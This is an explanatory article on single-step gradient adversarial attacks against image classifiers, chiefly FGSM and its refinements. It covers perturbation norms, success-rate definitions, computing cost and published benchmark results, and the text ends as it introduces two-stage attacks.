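# Single-step gradient attacks and their two-stage refinements: perturbation size, computing cost and success rate

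## Adversarial perturbations and the three quantities being traded

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most of the research concerns images, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. A single-step gradient attack produces such an input from one calculation of how the model's error depends on the input. The best known is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every value in the image by the same small amount. Iterative attacks repeat the calculation many times; the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). Two-stage attacks keep a faint uniform change and add more where the model seems most sensitive. With any of these methods, a higher success rate requires either a larger change to the image or more computation.

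An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class. A 32 × 32 colour image, the format used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, with three colour channels per pixel. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is, given the correct label *y*. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

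Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(x,y)$. This gradient has one entry for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. If an entry is 2, raising that input value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02, provided the slope stays roughly constant over that interval.

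Computing that gradient requires the model's architecture and weights, and an attack with this access is called a white-box attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call assuming this access conservative but realistic, because an attacker without it can train a substitute model and transfer the adversarial examples to the real one.

An untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack tries to produce a specific one, which is harder. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an early example in which a faint perturbation makes the network AlexNet label a dog as an ostrich. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the chosen class, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one drawn at random.

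### Size

The perturbation δ is the altered image minus the original, and its size depends on the norm that measures it. The max norm, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest single change. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of absolute changes. A perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size an attack may reach in a stated norm. For an input of *n* values the norms constrain one another:

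$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

A perturbation reaches the lower limits when it changes only one value and the upper limits when it changes all of them by the same amount. FGSM is at the upper end. If it moves each of 3,072 values by 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale), the $\ell_2$ size is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, and the $\ell_1$ size is about 96. The true figures are slightly lower because some values near 0 or 1 can't move the full 8/255 without leaving that range.

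Those sizes look odd beside the customary budgets for each norm, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adopts for CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Every value changed by 8/255 | Customary budget |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | 96.4 | 12 |

A perturbation that changes every value by the full max-norm budget exceeds the $\ell_2$ budget by a factor of three and a half and the $\ell_1$ budget by a factor of eight. The mismatch can grow with resolution. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by 4/255, the usual max-norm budget for the ImageNet dataset, gives an $\ell_1$ size of roughly 2,360, while the usual $\ell_1$ budget is 40. Being "robust at the standard budget" therefore means passing quite different tests in different norms.

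This makes real results harder to interpret. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) compares a lower-compute training method with PGD-based training on MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of digits. The lower-compute method performs about as well for small $\ell_2$ perturbations but trails by 35 percentage points at a max-norm budget of 0.15. Because each image has 784 values, a max-norm budget of ε allows an $\ell_2$ size of up to 28ε, so the max-norm tests allow perturbed images much further from the original.

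The choice of norm matters even more for attacks that treat regions differently. Raising a uniform change of 4/255 to 12/255 on a tenth of the values triples the perturbation's max norm, but increases its $\ell_2$ norm by 34% and its $\ell_1$ norm by 20%. A claim that two such attacks are "the same size" is therefore incomplete unless the norm is specified.

Perturbations of equal size in one norm can also differ in how widely they spread the change. An $\ell_1$ budget of 4 allows four values to change by the full range, or about 64 values to change by 16/255. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measure the spread by the effective support, $\|\delta\|_1^2/\|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals 4 in the first case and about 64 in the second. They kept the $\ell_1$ budget, capped each individual change, and found that most of the attacks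 did not need large individual changes. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or tighter preserved a median 97% of the uncapped success rate on inputs the model had classified correctly, while the median peak change fell by 80%.

An attack may use less than its full budget, so two attacks with the same budget can produce perturbations of different sizes. To account for this, Shirian and colleagues took the $\ell_1$ size of each successful capped attack's perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget.

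### Success

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly under attack. The two often do not add up to 100%, because models misclassify some inputs even without an attack.

Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 450 of those 900. Robust accuracy is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. The attack's success rate ranges from 45% to 55%, depending on the definition. It is 45% if the 450 new errors are divided by all 1,000 images, 50% if they are divided by the 900 images the model originally classified correctly, and 55% if all 1,000 images count and the model's 100 original errors are included as successes.

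Papers differ on which inputs to count when calculating the success rate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, to separate the attack's effect from ordinary error. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the same denominator. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, divides by all inputs, so robust accuracy is exactly one minus the success rate. When only correctly classified inputs are counted, that relationship holds only for a model with 100% clean accuracy, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes. In general, if *A* is the accuracy before the attack and *S* is the success rate on correctly classified inputs, robust accuracy is *A*(1 − *S*). In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

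The discrepancy is minor for an accurate model but can dominate the result for a weak one. In AttackBench, for example, one library's version of APGD, an attack that adapts PGD's step size automatically, made a single forward pass and never computed a gradient. Its listed success rate is still 5.2% against an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 61% against a model with a certified defence, presumably because each model already got those images wrong.

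### Cost

Computation is easiest to count in passes through the model. A forward pass computes an image's class scores, and a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss. A gradient evaluation takes one of each, and FGSM needs exactly one gradient evaluation. Counting steps is less reliable because some attacks use several passes per step, restart from several starting points, or search over their own settings. Cinà and colleagues, who point this out, cap the total number of forward and backward passes at 2,000 per image, equivalent to 1,000 steps of a simple iterative attack. The number of passes is still an approximate measure, since a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward one.

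Running time is a poorer measure. In AttackBench, five implementations of PGD attacked the same undefended CIFAR-10 model with about 1,000 forward and 980 to 990 backward passes each, but took from 261 to 799 seconds. Batching accounts for some of the variation in such timings. A graphics processor handles many images in parallel, so the time per image depends on how many are processed together and whether the code can keep them together. Cinà and colleagues report 711.5 seconds for APGD and 281.8 for PGD with batches of 128, but 10.0 seconds for each with one image at a time. A likely reason is that only one of the libraries they tested lets each image in a batch have its own budget. Running times also depend on the processor, so they warn that these may not be comparable across hardware.

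Computing time can be used to compare attacks, but it is a bad measure of defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if an adversarial example takes one second to find on one model and ten seconds on another, the second model is no more robust, because an adversarial example exists for both.

### Comparing two attacks

Attacks come in two designs, and each reports a different quantity. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and tries to make the loss as large as possible within it:

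$$\max_\delta L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

FGSM and PGD both belong here, and the natural result is a success rate at that ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to the model misclassifying } x+\delta .$$

In both cases the altered values must stay between 0 and 1. A minimum-norm attack produces a distance for each image, which is an upper bound on the true minimum because a better search might find a smaller perturbation. Success rate is nearly useless for these attacks, since with no limit on size any attack should eventually succeed, even if it has to turn the image into a picture of something else. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends reporting the distances instead.

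Neither design settles which of two attacks is better without some further control. Suppose attack A fools 70% of images at 8/255 with one gradient evaluation, and attack B fools 90% at 8/255 with forty. B may have the better method, or it may just have had more attempts. If B had also used a larger perturbation, such as 10/255, the comparison would not support any conclusion. A usable comparison holds two of the quantities equal and lets the third vary: success at equal size and computation, size at equal success and computation, or computation at equal size and success. The exception is when one attack succeeds more often despite using a smaller perturbation and less computation, since it is then better even though the conditions were unequal. Scionis and colleagues have a result close to this. Under $\ell_2$, their combination of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack, a widely used sequence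 of four attacks, on 12 of 13 models with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

An evaluation can also plot robust accuracy over a range of ε instead of reporting it at a single value. Minimum-norm attacks produce this curve with little extra computation, since robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images for which the attack's smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run at each ε, or a binary search for every image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* also plots success rate against the number of iterations or queries, which shows how success depends on the amount of computation. Results at a single ε can mislead because the curves of different defences cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from its usual $\ell_2$ value on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. *How to compare adversarial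 robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counted 22 robustness papers from three major conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one threshold.

AttackBench is the most thorough attempt so far to compare attacks under the same conditions. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also describes the problem it addresses, which is that each new attack beats its predecessors in tests that use different models, code and amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues wrap each model in software that counts passes. Once an attack reaches 2,000, the wrapper returns zero gradients, which halts progress, and keeps the best adversarial example found so far rather than the last one. They convert fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones by searching for the smallest ε that works. They double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have bracketed that value, then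 narrow the bracket.

Their score, called optimality, rests on the accuracy curve. For every image they take the smallest successful change that any attack in the benchmark found, and draw the curve for this imaginary best attack. If $\rho_0$ is the model's clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, and $A$ the area under a curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, then

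$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}} .$$

A score of 100% means the attack matched the smallest known change on every image. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 model in the max norm, FGSM scored 56.2%, although it fooled the model on 99.8% of all images when ε had no limit. The five PGD implementations scored between 77.4% and 96.9%, so the choice of software library alone changed PGD's score by almost 20 points.

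AttackBench sets the same limit on computation for every attack, but attacks can use very different amounts within it. FGSM, a single-step attack, used 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image, while PGD used close to 2,000 passes in total. FGSM could have used even fewer than 60, because the gradient at the original image is the same for every ε the search tries, so one backward pass would have been enough. The scores therefore compare what each attack achieves when allowed up to 2,000 passes, and they don't show how PGD would do with 60.

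## The fast gradient sign method

FGSM needs only one gradient evaluation because it replaces the loss, which is hard to maximise, with a linear approximation whose maximum has a simple formula. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where they also argued that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions.

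### Derivation

Write *g* for the gradient $\nabla_x L(x,y)$, with one entry $g_i$ for each of the *n* input values. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly

$$L(x+\delta,y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no $\delta_i$ exceeds ε in size. Each $\delta_i$ appears in one term only, and a max-norm budget limits each one separately, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. The term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full size ε, which makes it $\varepsilon|g_i|$. Doing this for every input value gives

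$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{first-order gain} = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i| = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 .$$

The sign function returns +1, −1 or 0. To first order, no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss by more than FGSM's. This guarantee applies only to the max norm, and it does not establish how far from the original image the first-order approximation holds.

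As an algorithm, FGSM has four steps:

1. Run a forward pass on *x* and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Run a backward pass to obtain *g*.
3. Add ε to every input value whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract ε where it is negative.
4. Clip the result to the valid range, usually 0 to 1.

The last step, clipping, is optional in the CleverHans attack library (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016), but without it the output may not be a valid image. FGSM is still optimal to first order with clipping. If a pixel value is 0.98 and its gradient is positive, the attack can raise the value by only 0.02, but raising it to 1 is still the best available choice. The total gain is then slightly below $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.

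The targeted version computes the loss for the chosen wrong class *t* and steps downhill:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big).$$

This makes class *t* more probable to first order, but another class may still score highest. Goodfellow and colleagues ran a related test on CIFAR-10, starting from random noise instead of photographs and taking one gradient step towards a chosen class. The step always succeeded for frog and truck but only 24.7% of the time for airplane, and the success rate averaged 75.3% over the ten classes. They expected lower rates on datasets with more classes, because a step towards one class is then more likely to also raise another class's score.

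Under an $\ell_2$ budget the entries of δ compete for a shared total, so the attacker should spend more on the values with larger gradients. The best step lies along the gradient itself:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{first-order gain} = \varepsilon\|g\|_2 .$$

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this as the "Fast Gradient L2" method, together with a variant that divides the gradient by its largest entry. That variant stays within the same max-norm budget as FGSM but uses the full ε only where the gradient is largest, so its first-order gain never exceeds FGSM's and is usually smaller.

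### A linear example

Suppose a classifier takes four numbers as input and has the weights (2, −1, 0.5, −3). It multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. It assigns class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. Suppose also that an input of class A has a score of 0.8, and that the attacker can change each number by at most 0.2 (a max-norm limit of 0.2).

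To lower the score, FGSM moves each input against the sign of its weight, so the perturbation is (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2, +0.2). The four changes lower the score by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, a total of 0.2 × 6.5 = 1.3, where 6.5 is the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. The score falls to −0.5, which flips the label.

Random noise of the same size is much less effective. If each input moves up or down by 0.2 at random, the average change in the score is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.76. Only three of the 16 possible sign patterns lower the score by more than 0.8, so a random pattern flips the label less than a fifth of the time.

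The score reaches zero when 6.5ε = 0.8, so the smallest sufficient budget is about 0.123. For a linear classifier, this is the exact max-norm distance to the boundary, because no perturbation with a smaller max norm can lower the score by 0.8.

The ranking changes under the $\ell_2$ norm. The FGSM perturbation has an $\ell_2$ size of 0.2 × √4 = 0.4. A step of the same $\ell_2$ size along the gradient lowers the score by 0.4 × 3.775 ≈ 1.51, compared with 1.3 for FGSM, but it changes the fourth input by 0.32, well over the max-norm budget of 0.2. Each method lowers the score the most for a given size in its own norm.

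### Why small changes add up

FGSM works on images because they have many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues started from the fact that an ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per channel and so discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A sensible classifier should ignore changes that small, but a linear one can't because it adds up their effects across all the inputs. If there are *n* inputs and the average weight has magnitude *m*, FGSM changes the score by ε*mn*, which grows in proportion to *n* while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

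A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and ε is 8/255. Each value then changes the score by only about 0.0003, but together they change it by about 0.96. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the total change would have a standard deviation of about 0.017. The ratio of the full change to this standard deviation is the square root of *n*, the number of values, which is about 55 for this image and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

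The argument assumes that weights do not shrink as the number of inputs grows. If they shrink just enough to keep their $\ell_2$ norm constant, the FGSM effect grows with √*n* instead of *n*. The effect of random noise then stays constant, so FGSM's advantage over noise still grows with √*n*.

A result from Goodfellow and colleagues fits this account. They trained a neural network on images with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, to test whether training with noise would protect it. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

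"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests a case in which the linear approximation is exact. A logistic regression model, which computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability, learned to separate handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. For this model, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the max-norm box, because it moves every image's score towards the wrong class by ε times the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, which is the largest possible shift.

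With more than two classes, FGSM no longer has that guarantee, even for a linear model. Each wrong class has its own best direction, and usually no single perturbation suits them all. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights these directions by the current probabilities, so the resulting perturbation may be a compromise between classes when targeting one would have worked better.

### The original results

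Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several kinds of model. The shallow softmax classifier in the table is a linear model with several classes. A maxout network is a neural network whose units output the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs near particular points.

| Dataset | Model | ε, max norm | Error under FGSM | Average confidence on errors |
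|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shallow softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These error rates count every attacked image, including any that the model misclassified before the attack. This makes little difference for the maxout network on MNIST, since networks of this kind mislabelled only about 1% of unaltered digits.

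The budgets were large. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the 255-step scale, eight times the 8/255 now customary for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. For CIFAR-10, they rescaled the images so that the values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, which made ε = 0.1 a fifth of a standard deviation, not a change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 87.15% result therefore can't be compared with modern results at 8/255.

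"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" demonstrated the method on one ImageNet photograph. A perturbation with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed the label that GoogLeNet gave the photograph. This showed that a tiny single-step change could fool a large network, but the paper reported no ImageNet error rate to show how often it would.

The RBF result supports the linear explanation better than the high error rates do. The RBF network was wrong on more than half the images, but its average confidence on those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered images. The more linear models stayed confident far from their training data. Averaging several models did not help much. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of examples aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% of examples aimed at one member.

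Two years later, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported FGSM attacks on the network Inception v3 using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε from 2 to 128 on the 255-step scale. Even at ε = 2, FGSM halved the share of images on which the network's first choice was correct. Accuracy stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32, then declined slowly to almost zero at 128. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* gives an error rate over all images of 63 to 69% for ε between 2 and 32.

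Increasing the perturbation budget sixteenfold added at most six percentage points to the error rate, although the first-order gain, $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, should also have grown sixteenfold. The linear approximation was therefore useful for the smallest step but was a poor predictor for larger ones.

### How a step can overshoot

One way for this to happen is that the loss bends along the path. Let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so that the model is right when the margin is positive. Suppose that for some image the margin after a step of size *t* in the FGSM direction is

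$$m(t) = 0.5 - 10t + 40t^2 .$$

The slope at *t* = 0 is −10, so the linear approximation puts the boundary at *t* = 0.05 and gives a margin of −2 at *t* = 0.25. The actual margin changes quite differently with *t*.

| Step size *t* | Linear prediction | Actual margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Correct |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | Correct |
| 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Wrong |
| 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.1 | Wrong |
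| 0.20 | −1.5 | 0.1 | Correct |
| 0.25 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Correct |

The attack succeeds only for *t* between about 0.07 and 0.18. An attacker who takes the full step allowed by a budget of 0.25 fails and leaves the image with exactly its original margin.

FGSM can become less effective as ε grows because it always uses the whole budget. A larger budget doesn't make an image safer from the best possible attack, since any perturbation allowed at ε = 0.15 is also allowed at ε = 0.25. The CleverHans report states that larger values of ε make misclassification more likely, which is a reasonable rule of thumb for small steps but can fail for larger ones.

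The remedy is to try several step sizes, which adds little computation because they all use the same gradient and each further trial needs only a forward pass. In the example, trying 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 finds two that work and takes one gradient evaluation and five extra forward passes. A search that doubles ε after each failure, as AttackBench's does, can still miss a narrow range of working values like this one. If it started at 0.25, it would move further away from that range.

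Goodfellow and colleagues had expected overshooting to be rare. They traced a maxout network's ten class scores for a single MNIST digit as ε varied, and found that the scores followed long, nearly straight segments and that the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. They concluded that adversarial examples occur for almost any sufficiently large ε in the right direction. One digit on one network is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the claim fits poorly with the ImageNet results, where accuracy stays level over a range of ε. But those results do not show how common overshooting is. Accuracy could stay level because the same images fail at every ε in that range, or because some images recover while others fail for the first time.

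*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the linear assumption directly. Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces joined at bends, and the paper examined the pieces along a straight line between two inputs. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the function had significantly more bends in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the fundamental assumption behind the linear explanation.

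That conclusion is right if the assumption is that the network is exactly linear between the image and its adversarial version. But a path with many slight bends can stay close to a straight line, so the number of bends doesn't measure how far the loss departs from its linear prediction. FGSM also only needs the loss to keep rising until the image crosses a decision boundary. The linear account therefore still explains why one gradient is so informative, but it gives no reliable way to choose the step size.

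### What the sign discards

FGSM treats a gradient entry of 0.001 exactly like an entry of 10. Under a max-norm budget this is correct for a single step, because changing one value by ε leaves just as much budget for the others. It also makes the step independent of the gradient's overall scale, which can be tiny when a model is confident. The cost is that the step points away from the gradient. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, give the angle θ between the two, for a gradient with no zero entries:

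$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2} .$$

The cosine is 1 if all entries have the same magnitude, and approaches 1/√*n* if one entry dominates. It equals the sign step's first-order gain divided by that of a gradient step with the same $\ell_2$ size. In the linear example it is 6.5/(2 × 3.775), or 0.86, which is the ratio of 1.3 to 1.51. For ImageNet networks, Cheng and colleagues measured cosines of about 0.6 along a sign-based iterative attack. In these attacks, a sign step therefore has about 40% less first-order gain than a gradient step of the same $\ell_2$ size.

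Two methods from 2021 are meant to recover some of that loss. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proposes the staircase sign method, which keeps the sign but makes larger changes to values with larger gradients. It sorts the gradient entries by magnitude and divides them into *K* groups of equal size. The values in the lowest group move by 1/*K* of the normal step, those in the next by 3/*K*, and so on up to (2*K* − 1)/*K*. These multipliers average 1 and, with the paper's setting of *K* = 64, run from about 0.02 to 1.98.

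Cheng and colleagues dropped the sign altogether. Their fixed-scale version multiplies the gradient by a constant, so that the step has the same $\ell_2$ size as the sign step, and then clips any value that leaves the max-norm budget. Their adaptive version uses a larger constant. It ranks the gradient entries from smallest to largest, picks the entry at a chosen rank, and scales the gradient until that entry produces a full normal step. All the larger entries then produce more than a full step, until clipping stops them. (A hyperbolic tangent in place of the sign, which some two-stage attacks use, is another way of keeping part of the magnitude.)

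Applying each rule once to the linear example shows its trade-offs. The staircase rows use *K* = 4, which puts each input in its own group.

| Single step | Largest change | $\ell_2$ size | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Scaled gradient, before clipping | 0.32 | 0.40 | 1.51 |
| Scaled gradient, clipped to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Staircase, before clipping | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.73 |
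| Staircase, clipped to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.18 |

Both alternatives beat FGSM before clipping, but they exceed the max-norm budget. Once clipped, they do worse than FGSM, because FGSM is optimal to first order under that budget and a linear model has no higher-order terms. The clipped steps are more efficient for their $\ell_2$ size but leave part of the max-norm budget unused.

The case for these methods therefore depends on attacks that take many small steps. The early steps of such attacks rarely reach the perturbation budget, and the attack can follow the gradient more closely before clipping changes the perturbation. Almost all the experiments in both papers used such attacks, with 10 or 20 steps, 1,000 ImageNet-style images and usually a budget of 16/255. The results do not show that either rule improves single-step FGSM.

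Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the ordinary sign with the staircase raised the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient of an ensemble of three networks from 0.64 to 0.84, averaged over 1,000 images at the first step. Against the networks that supplied the gradients, the staircase could often add little, because the plain iterative attack already produced the target label on almost every image. It helped more against three networks with built-in defences that remove noise from internal features, where the plain iterative attack reached the target class on 10.1% of images and the staircase version on 19.9%.

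The largest gains came on networks that had not supplied the gradient. On these networks, the average targeted success rate rose from 10.5% to 21.4% for one attack that randomly transforms the image before each gradient calculation, but only from 0.8% to 2.8% for the plain iterative attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better match with the attacked network's gradient.

Their comparison uses the same max-norm budget and number of steps for both methods, but the $\ell_2$ size of each step differs. When *K* is large, the staircase multipliers are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and have a root mean square of about 1.15, so a staircase step is about 15% longer than a sign step before clipping, even though the average change per value is the same. Some of the reported gain could come from that extra length.

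Cheng and colleagues reported step lengths as well as directions, which makes their results easier to interpret. They compared untargeted iterative attacks that had the same max-norm budget and number of steps, using Inception v3 to compute the perturbations.

| Rule for each step | Average cosine with gradient | Average $\ell_2$ step, sign = 1 | Success on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.63 | 1.00 | 29.4% |
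| Fixed-scale gradient | 0.98 | 0.92 | 41.9% |
| Adaptive-scale gradient | 0.92 | 1.73 | 48.7% |

The fixed-scale version gained 12.5 points with slightly shorter steps, so the gain probably came from better step directions. The adaptive version gained more, but its steps were 73% longer, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from direction and how much from step size. A larger final perturbation may also have contributed to the fixed-scale gain, because steps that keep pointing the same way add up to a larger total than steps that partly cancel. The measured lengths are averages over steps and don't show the size of the final perturbation.

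Clipping limited the benefit, as the linear example suggests. When Cheng and colleagues added momentum, which carries earlier gradients into each new step, the fixed-scale version did only slightly better than the sign on Inception v4 (56.2% compared with 55.1%) and slightly worse on some other networks. By the tenth step, clipping affected 15% of the values with momentum, compared with 0.8% without it.

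### Choosing the step length for each image

The other weakness of FGSM is that every image gets the same ε, whether it lies close to a boundary or far from one. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, instead estimates the distance to the boundary and makes the step just long enough to reach it. For the current class *c* and another class *k*, let $f_c$ and $f_k$ be their scores. The estimated $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary between the two classes is

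$$d_k = \frac{f_c - f_k}{\|\nabla f_c - \nabla f_k\|_2} .$$

The numerator is the gap in scores, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a change to the image can close it. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest $d_k$, moves the image that distance towards it, and repeats the calculation until the label changes.

The estimate is exact in the linear example. The distance to the boundary is 0.8/3.775, or about 0.212, while the smallest FGSM perturbation that reaches the boundary has an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.246. The DeepFool step is 14% smaller in this norm, but its largest single change is 0.168, compared with 0.123 for FGSM.

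On a curved path, one step can easily fall short. If the margin along the DeepFool direction were 0.5 − 10*t* + 40*t*², the first step would stop at *t* = 0.05, where the margin is still 0.1. Further steps would move to about 0.067 and then 0.069, approaching the boundary without crossing it, so the attack would need to lengthen a step slightly to cross. FGSM goes too far on this curve and single-step DeepFool doesn't go far enough, because both extrapolate from the slope at the starting point.

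*You Only Attack Once* (2024) proposes a version, called YOAO, that is meant to succeed in a single step. YOAO picks the class whose gradient differs most from that of the current class, on the grounds that the classifier is most sensitive in that direction, rather than the class with the smallest estimated distance.

That rule uses only one of the two quantities in the distance formula. Suppose one class has a score gap of 1 and a gradient difference of 2, so its boundary is at a distance of 0.5. A second class has a gap of 6 and a gradient difference of 3, so its boundary is at a distance of 2. YOAO would choose the second class, although its boundary is four times as far away. The longer step may well change the label more often, but it does so with a larger perturbation.

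The published figures fit that explanation. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, *You Only Attack Once* reports a success rate of 93.81% for YOAO in one step and 23.15% for DeepFool limited to one step, but YOAO's perturbation was more than 70 times as large (a listed $\ell_2$ size of 3.83, compared with 0.05). On MNIST, YOAO's success rate was 66.5% with a size of 9.01, and DeepFool's was 30.2% with a size of 1.53. Neither comparison shows that YOAO's new choice of class is better at equal size.

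The perturbation sizes are hard to interpret. In the same table, FGSM has an $\ell_2$ size of 41.26 on CIFAR-10, but changing every value by 8/255 gives a size of only 1.74. Either the attack used a very large perturbation budget or the sizes are on a different scale.

The CIFAR-10 success rates are also hard to interpret because the classifier was only 60% accurate. The paper's formula divides successes by all test images, and the classifier would get 40% of those wrong before any attack. DeepFool's success rate of 23.15% is lower than that, so it must exclude at least some of the original errors, perhaps by counting only changed predictions. It is unclear whether the other attacks' rates also exclude them. YOAO's one-step success rate dropped to 38% on a classifier with 95.45% accuracy, and this figure is more informative about well-trained models.

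YOAO's single step also requires several gradient evaluations, because it compares the gradients of all the classes. This takes one forward pass and normally ten backward passes on CIFAR-10, and would take a thousand backward passes on ImageNet. *You Only Attack Once* acknowledges that the attack is slow when there are many classes. On CIFAR-10, it reports 0.062 seconds per image for YOAO, 0.056 for one step of DeepFool and 0.003 for FGSM. An attacker could therefore run FGSM about twenty times in the time YOAO takes, enough to test many step sizes or to recompute the gradient between smaller steps.

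## A uniform baseline with extra perturbation in sensitive regions

DeepFool and YOAO vary the step size from image to image. A two-stage attack varies it within a single image, adding more perturbation in the regions that seem most sensitive. The reasoning is that a network that labels a photograph as a dog probably relies more on the dog's face than on the grass behind it, so extra perturbation should do more damage on the face.

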